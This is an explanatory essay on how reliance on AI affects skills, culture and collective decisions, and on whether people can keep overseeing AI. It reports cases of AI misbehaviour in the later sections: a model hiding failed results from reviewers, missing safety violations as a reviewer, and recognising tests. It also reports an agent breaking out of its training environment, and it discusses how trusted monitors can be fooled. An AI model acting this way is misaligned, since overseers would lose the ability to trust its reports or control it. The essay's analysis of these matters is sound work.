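The numbers don't clearly conflict either. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. A modest decline would fit both ranges. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, calls that study's results reassuring because doctors' unaided detection did not decline over about three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

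Patients might still be better off with the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A small loss of unaided skill would then matter mainly when the software was unavailable or missed something.

### Practice that people skip

Beginners who let a machine do the work may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors had before they started using it. Some medical educators call this "never-skilling".

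Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people. Half of the participants, roughly, had an AI assistant for the first set of problems, and it could give them the answer on request. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer. On those last three problems, the results were:

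| Task and people analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because it dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped weak participants pass that test. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

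How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. The groups had scored similarly at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

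Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so some people may just have been annoyed to lose the assistant.

In a longer trial in schools, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but that these students then did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines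 whether the same pattern appears outside experiments, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

Other results are more encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and did them no detectable harm afterwards, although they learned nothing from it. In another study it cites, people made better decisions alone after an AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative than after it had explained only its own choice. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's progress depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

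Several randomised trials provide fairly strong evidence that people learn less when a machine gives them answers. There is much less evidence that relying on AI makes people lose skills they already have, or that any loss lasts.

### A million and a half conversations

Puzzles and polyps have right answers, but people also ask AI about their marriages, their enemies and their purpose in life. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, rated them and summarised the patterns. The ratings covered three kinds of potential disempowerment:

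- A conversation could distort someone's beliefs. In some, Claude told users who feared persecution that ordinary technical glitches confirmed a conspiracy against them.
- It could distort value judgements, as when users asked whether a partner was "toxic" and accepted the verdict without working out what they themselves wanted from the relationship.
- It could distort actions. Some users asked for every message to a romantic interest, including when to send it, and appeared to send the words unchanged.

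Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more frequent, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

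Small rates can still involve many people. If people held 100 million conversations with AI a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 severe cases daily, and a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person may have several of these conversations in a day. Rates may also differ for other companies' models and users.

These figures measure potential harm, since a user who receives a ready-made message may rewrite it or never send it. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

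Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in low numbers. The other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and had already argued that the danger was serious. Claude did the rating, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But there were only four levels, so a case it rated "severe" might be one that a person would call moderate.

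To look for a trend, the researchers used a different set of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The apparent rise is therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming worse for people, but it is a reason to keep measuring.

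Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They rated conversations much lower when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but people who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false. Training on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. However, when the researchers used one of Anthropic's standard scoring models to choose between possible replies, disempowering replies did not become much more or less common.

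### Words, ideas and songs

If many people take advice and wording from the same few models, their culture may change too. Some experiments have found that AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without AI ideas.

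AI can also shift opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. Their texts and their answers to a survey afterwards both leaned towards that side. Speech may be changing as well. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. But some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, and a change in vocabulary does not necessarily mean a change in opinion.

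In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that culture is where people could lose influence most easily without noticing. People know when they have lost a job, but culture shapes what they want, so if AI changed the culture, they might want the result. This is a good reason not to treat contentment as proof that nothing is wrong. But the argument is hard to test, since it could explain any lack of complaint. People have also always absorbed their tastes from others.

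Sahoo does propose things to measure, including how much of the culture that people pay attention to is human work. Music shows why attention is a better measure than output. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, generated by people or programs trying to collect royalties. If that share still held, genuine listening to AI music would be well under 1% of all streams.

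So far, AI has greatly increased the supply of music without taking over what people hear. But Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which partly explains the low figure. If a service did recommend them, listeners might not mind.

### From one person's reliance to everyone's

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Fifteen minutes of work on fractions cannot show that a society is losing influence over its future. People who rely on AI for arithmetic can still vote, organise a strike or sue a government department.

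Relying on AI could still affect group decisions in ways that no individual notices. Suppose a large town votes on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, and each resident, thinking independently, has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will almost certainly be right, because individual mistakes largely cancel out. Now suppose a fifth of residents copy the same AI model's answer, and that answer is wrong. About 60% of the rest vote correctly, which is only 48% of the town, so the majority is wrong. Copying by just over a sixth of residents would be enough to change the result. If the model is right, copying it makes the correct majority larger.

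The example assumes that the copiers all get the same answer, whereas real people use different models and ask different questions. The collective mistake it shows is also not yet a loss of influence, because residents who find out that the model was wrong can vote differently next time, much as the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments stopped trusting a bad adviser once they saw the correct answers. People would lose influence if they never discovered the mistake, or if so few still understood the question that nobody could make the case for changing course. None of these studies measured whether that is happening, so it remains unproven that individual reliance leads to a lasting collective loss of influence.

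## Can people stay in charge of work they no longer do?

People already direct experts whose work they could not do. The owner of a shipping line may be unable to navigate, a health minister may never have treated a patient, and patients agree to operations that only a surgeon fully understands. Each keeps some control because they choose the goal and can refuse the expert's plan or find another expert. If people could direct AI systems the same way, they could hand over most of the work and still decide what it is for.

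### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread about as gradually. New AI methods can arrive quickly, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. When American factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

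Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift towards telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. Specifying a task can be a large part of the job. When a company pays an outside firm to write software, for example, it takes a long time to explain exactly what the software should do.

Those who think people can stay in charge of automated work don't expect a person to check every output. Engineers already control machines by giving them only the permissions they need, making them stop automatically when they cross a limit, and keeping records for auditors. Businesses have a reason to pay for these safeguards, because a system nobody can control makes too many expensive mistakes.

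"AI as Normal Technology" predicted in 2025 that AI would spread slowly, and in most businesses it has so far. Its predictions about AI's abilities have held up less well. It doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, but the best AI systems now at least match professional forecasters. Slow adoption protects people least in AI research, because the companies that build the models are the quickest to use them.

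Narayanan and Kapoor have since acknowledged limits to their argument. In November 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it came soon, and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. The argument for a lasting human role therefore rests partly on the view that AI should not be allowed to make certain decisions.

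### Judging, replacing and punishing

Economists study delegation through principal–agent theory, in which a principal hands work to an agent, meaning anyone who acts for someone else. The agent usually knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. A car mechanic, for example, would like to do less work for the same money. The principal can still get good work if they can judge the results, replace the agent, and penalize failure.

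These conditions depend on one another. A mechanic who gains an amount g by charging for a part he never fitted will stay honest, if he cares only about money, when

p × F > g

A seller has a financial reason not to cheat a customer only if the chance of being found out, multiplied by what it would then cost him in refunds, fines and lost business, is more than he gains by cheating. If he gains £100 and customers find out one time in twenty, the penalty has to be more than £2,000. A customer who can't judge the work at all can't deter him, however large the fine.

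Patients can't judge surgery, but they rely on people who can. Medical schools fail weak students, other surgeons give second opinions, and courts hear claims of negligence. So the person in charge doesn't need to understand the work, as long as some competent person does and has no reason to hide the truth.

AI systems meet the condition about replacement fairly well today. A company can often switch from one developer's model to another's in days, much faster than it could replace its staff. But a replacement helps only if it doesn't share the first model's fault, and few companies can train the most capable models. Replacing AI systems with people also gets harder as fewer people practise the work.

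An AI system can't be punished the way a mechanic can, because it has no savings to lose and no licence to revoke. Developers can change its behaviour directly by retraining it, which no employer can do to a mechanic. But training acts only on the faults people detect, so it may teach a system to hide its faults instead of correcting them. Courts can still punish the company that built or used the system if somebody can prove what went wrong.

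Replacing and punishing therefore both depend heavily on being able to judge the results.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer sometimes takes far less skill than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can multiply can check them in an hour.

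Proof-checking programs such as Lean extend this to much harder mathematics. Someone writes a proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the ones before. A person who couldn't have invented the proof, and may not understand it, can still know that it is valid. This is why people could accept so many of the AI proofs of 2026 so quickly.

Someone still has to confirm that the machine proved the right statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Programmers chose these conventions for convenience, but a careless writer can use them by accident and produce a formal statement that is much easier to prove than the intended theorem. Lean would still accept a proof of it. A person who understands the question has to check the statement, but this usually means reading a page or so rather than thousands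 of lines.

Most work that people care about has no such checker. A city that lets an AI system redesign its schools might wait fifteen years to see how the pupils fare, and parents would then disagree about whether exam results, happiness or earnings mattered most. By then the city couldn't easily tell which decisions had caused the outcome. Voters face the same problem with a human education minister, but a minister makes far fewer decisions than an automated system could.

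People may be able to judge work they no longer do with help from other machines. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about a story they could not read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers and could support their claims with checked quotations. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is encouraging because the judges knew much less than the debaters. But every question had a right answer and the quotations were certain to be genuine, and neither would be true of a debate over school policy.

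### How much a sample catches

People can also check only a sample of what a machine does. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day for a company, and ten of them are harmful. Staff review 2% of the actions at random and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. On average they catch

10 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.16 harmful actions a day

The review catches about one harmful action every six days, out of roughly 62 that take place in that time. At five minutes per action, it takes nearly 17 hours a day, or the work of about two people. Reviewing every action would take more than a hundred people and would still miss two harmful ones a day.

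Whether this is good enough depends on the kind of harm. If all ten actions have the same cause, such as a misunderstood refund policy, catching one may let the company fix the rest. Sampling works well for repeated faults that people can correct afterwards. It is nearly useless against a single irreversible act, which this team would have a 1.6% chance of catching.

Penalties deter little when faults are so unlikely to be discovered. If a developer could save £1 million by skipping a safety test, and the resulting fault had the same 1.6% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed £62 million to make the test worth running.

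Reviewers catch more harmful actions when something directs them to the suspicious ones. If a separate program picked out the 200 most suspicious actions, and these included half of the harmful ones, the same two people would catch four a day instead of 0.16. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, have tested arrangements like this, in which a weaker but more trusted model selects which of a stronger model's outputs people should read. The gain depends on the stronger model being unable to make harmful actions look ordinary.

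### Do human overseers improve decisions?

Laws often require a person to review what a machine recommends. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made by a machine alone, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the machine, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assumed that people can reliably spot a machine's mistakes, and Green found that the evidence does not support this. He argued that the rules could do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting the blame to the official who approved its output. He proposed barring agencies from using a system until they had shown that it suited its purpose and that the planned oversight worked.

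Later research mostly supports him. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI and to worsen it when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, routinely overruling machines will help less as they improve.

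Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied real decisions by American bail judges, who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Human oversight can therefore improve decisions, but under a rule that puts any judge in charge, the judge will usually be one who does worse than the algorithm when overruling it.

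Overseers may also have goals of their own. In an experiment by the European Commission's research service, published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use risk scores to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, are a good counterexample. A technical fault gave some families the wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. These workers had their own information from the caller and the county's records, whereas Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk benefit claims had no information about why the model had picked those claims.

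Most of these studies measure average accuracy, but oversight has other purposes too. A person who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse might still prevent a rare disaster, and citizens may want a human to answer for a decision even if a machine would have made it more accurately. Still, the studies show that a person's presence guarantees very little. Overseers need enough time, the authority to say no, and information the machine lacks.

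### The AI Security Institute's letter

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned that even expert oversight might not keep up with AI. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave their reasons in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

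They describe two changes that reinforce each other. AI systems are doing more of the work of building new AI, which speeds up progress and leaves people less time to assess each model. People's ability to monitor the systems could weaken at the same time. As evidence of the first change, they cite Anthropic's estimate that AI led about a quarter of its research in August. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

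De Zoete and Burnikell conclude, though they "remain highly uncertain," that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. The letter also warns, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This doesn't show that the techniques will fail, but it does mean that anyone who expects them to work is relying on something other than test results.

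In the institute's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, hid failed results from reviewers. When the model itself acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts. That rose to 51% when it also saw a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The written reasoning may have made the violations seem justified. These results are a problem for plans to have AI systems check one another.

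In 85% of test runs, the model identified the situation as a possible test. This doesn't prove that it behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, because the model may behave well all the time or only when it detects a test.

The institute can test models only if companies let it. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It has evidently tested at least one OpenAI model since, but companies still have considerable influence over the testing because they can refuse it.

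### What each proposal would secure

Governments and AI companies have responded with proposals that would secure different conditions for delegation.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands. Three of the four concern people's ability to judge AI or stop it. The announcement names no penalty for a country or company that ignores the guardrails.

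In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, a slower pace for the most capable models, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.

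The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a new model would otherwise help produce its successor in 60 days, a 14-day wait would stretch that to at most 74 days, and a 90-day wait to at most 150. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

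The 14-day wait would matter much more if progress became very fast. If a model could produce its successor in three days, the wait would make each step take up to 17 days. It therefore guards against a runaway process more than it slows today's research. Although the wait gives people time to judge a model, it doesn't make that judgment easier.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in the company's own systems. The extra time therefore seems useful, though the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

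In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Their reason applies even to a machine that shares people's goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The proposal applies the condition about judging results as a limit on the agent rather than a demand on the principal.

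To place a limit, companies need a common measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the probability the model typically gives to the word that comes next)

If a model typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. At one in five, it is 5, so lower scores mean better predictions. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but later training or better tools can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction. A limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the abilities that worry people most. OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is a more relevant test.

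Bills before the US Congress would go further on enforcement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI, which would avoid the problem of supervising it.

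The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign the job of overseeing them to people with the necessary training and authority. Under the Act, overseers must also watch for automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

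| Proposal | Judging results | Stopping or replacing the system | Making failure costly | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Openness, incident reports and independent checks | People can step in | Nothing specified | Britain hopes for agreement in November 2027 |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and more time | Waiting periods and a slower pace | Existing liability law stays in force | Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily |
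| OpenAI's limits | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | No company passes a limit until it has that proof | Nothing specified | A proposal to other companies |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Government evaluations | A regulator can block dangerous models | Liability for unintended harm, in the SAFE AI draft | None is law |
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers for each high-risk system | Overseers can overrule or stop it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law, with these duties postponed |

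The EU's rules focus on individual decisions, where the research on human overseers is most discouraging. The other proposals focus mostly on the companies that build the models. That fits the evidence better, because in trading, flying and welfare, correction usually came from outside the organisation that ran the machine. But a rule for developers does little for a job applicant unfairly rejected by a lawful AI system, so neither approach can replace the other.

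### Cost, competition and enforcement

Inspecting AI companies costs little compared with what they spend. METR needed only a few staff to examine research at Anthropic. Delaying a model's release costs far more, because the company gives up income from it while still paying for staff and data centres. Companies that use AI face a similar choice between oversight and speed on a smaller scale. Each human approval adds wages and slows the work. The firm pays for all of this, but some of the benefit goes to customers or strangers whom a mistake would have harmed. Left to themselves, firms will therefore buy less oversight than would be best for everyone.

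Competition makes it harder for AI companies to be cautious. In September one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the closed environment where it was training. The company then paused work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. The difference between the wait Anthropic has adopted and the one its chief executive recommends also suggests this pressure. Shared rules would reduce it, but only if the important competitors joined. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that all AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". An agreement without the United States would leave out the country where the leading developers are based.

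Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He would rather lead by example, since other companies copy safety practices that help Anthropic to recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, which encourages everyone else to go faster. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does not make up for the extra speed. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it has followed the rules.

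The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a more basic objection to company plans in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei proposed a slower race while his own company was winning it. An interested party can still be right, and Anthropic does give something up by delaying. But Karpf's objection is hard to answer if the public is the principal and the company is its agent. When the company decides how strictly to supervise itself, the public has to rely on the company's promise and has no condition to hold it to.

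Enforcement would need someone who can see what the companies are doing. Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Britain's institute has expertise, but its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's funding. Even elected lawmakers can be refused information. When a House of Commons committee asked about the missing parts of METR's assessment, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not share them. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but said the information was too sensitive to release. That reason may be sincere, and a legislature could address it by letting a few officials with security clearance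 read the material in private.

The last difficulty is timing. The EU's duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, Britain hopes to sign its compact in November 2027, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. AI could be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, according to the extrapolation from the company's own figures. That may well be too early, but if it is roughly right, people will be relying on voluntary measures when they most need to know whether those measures work.
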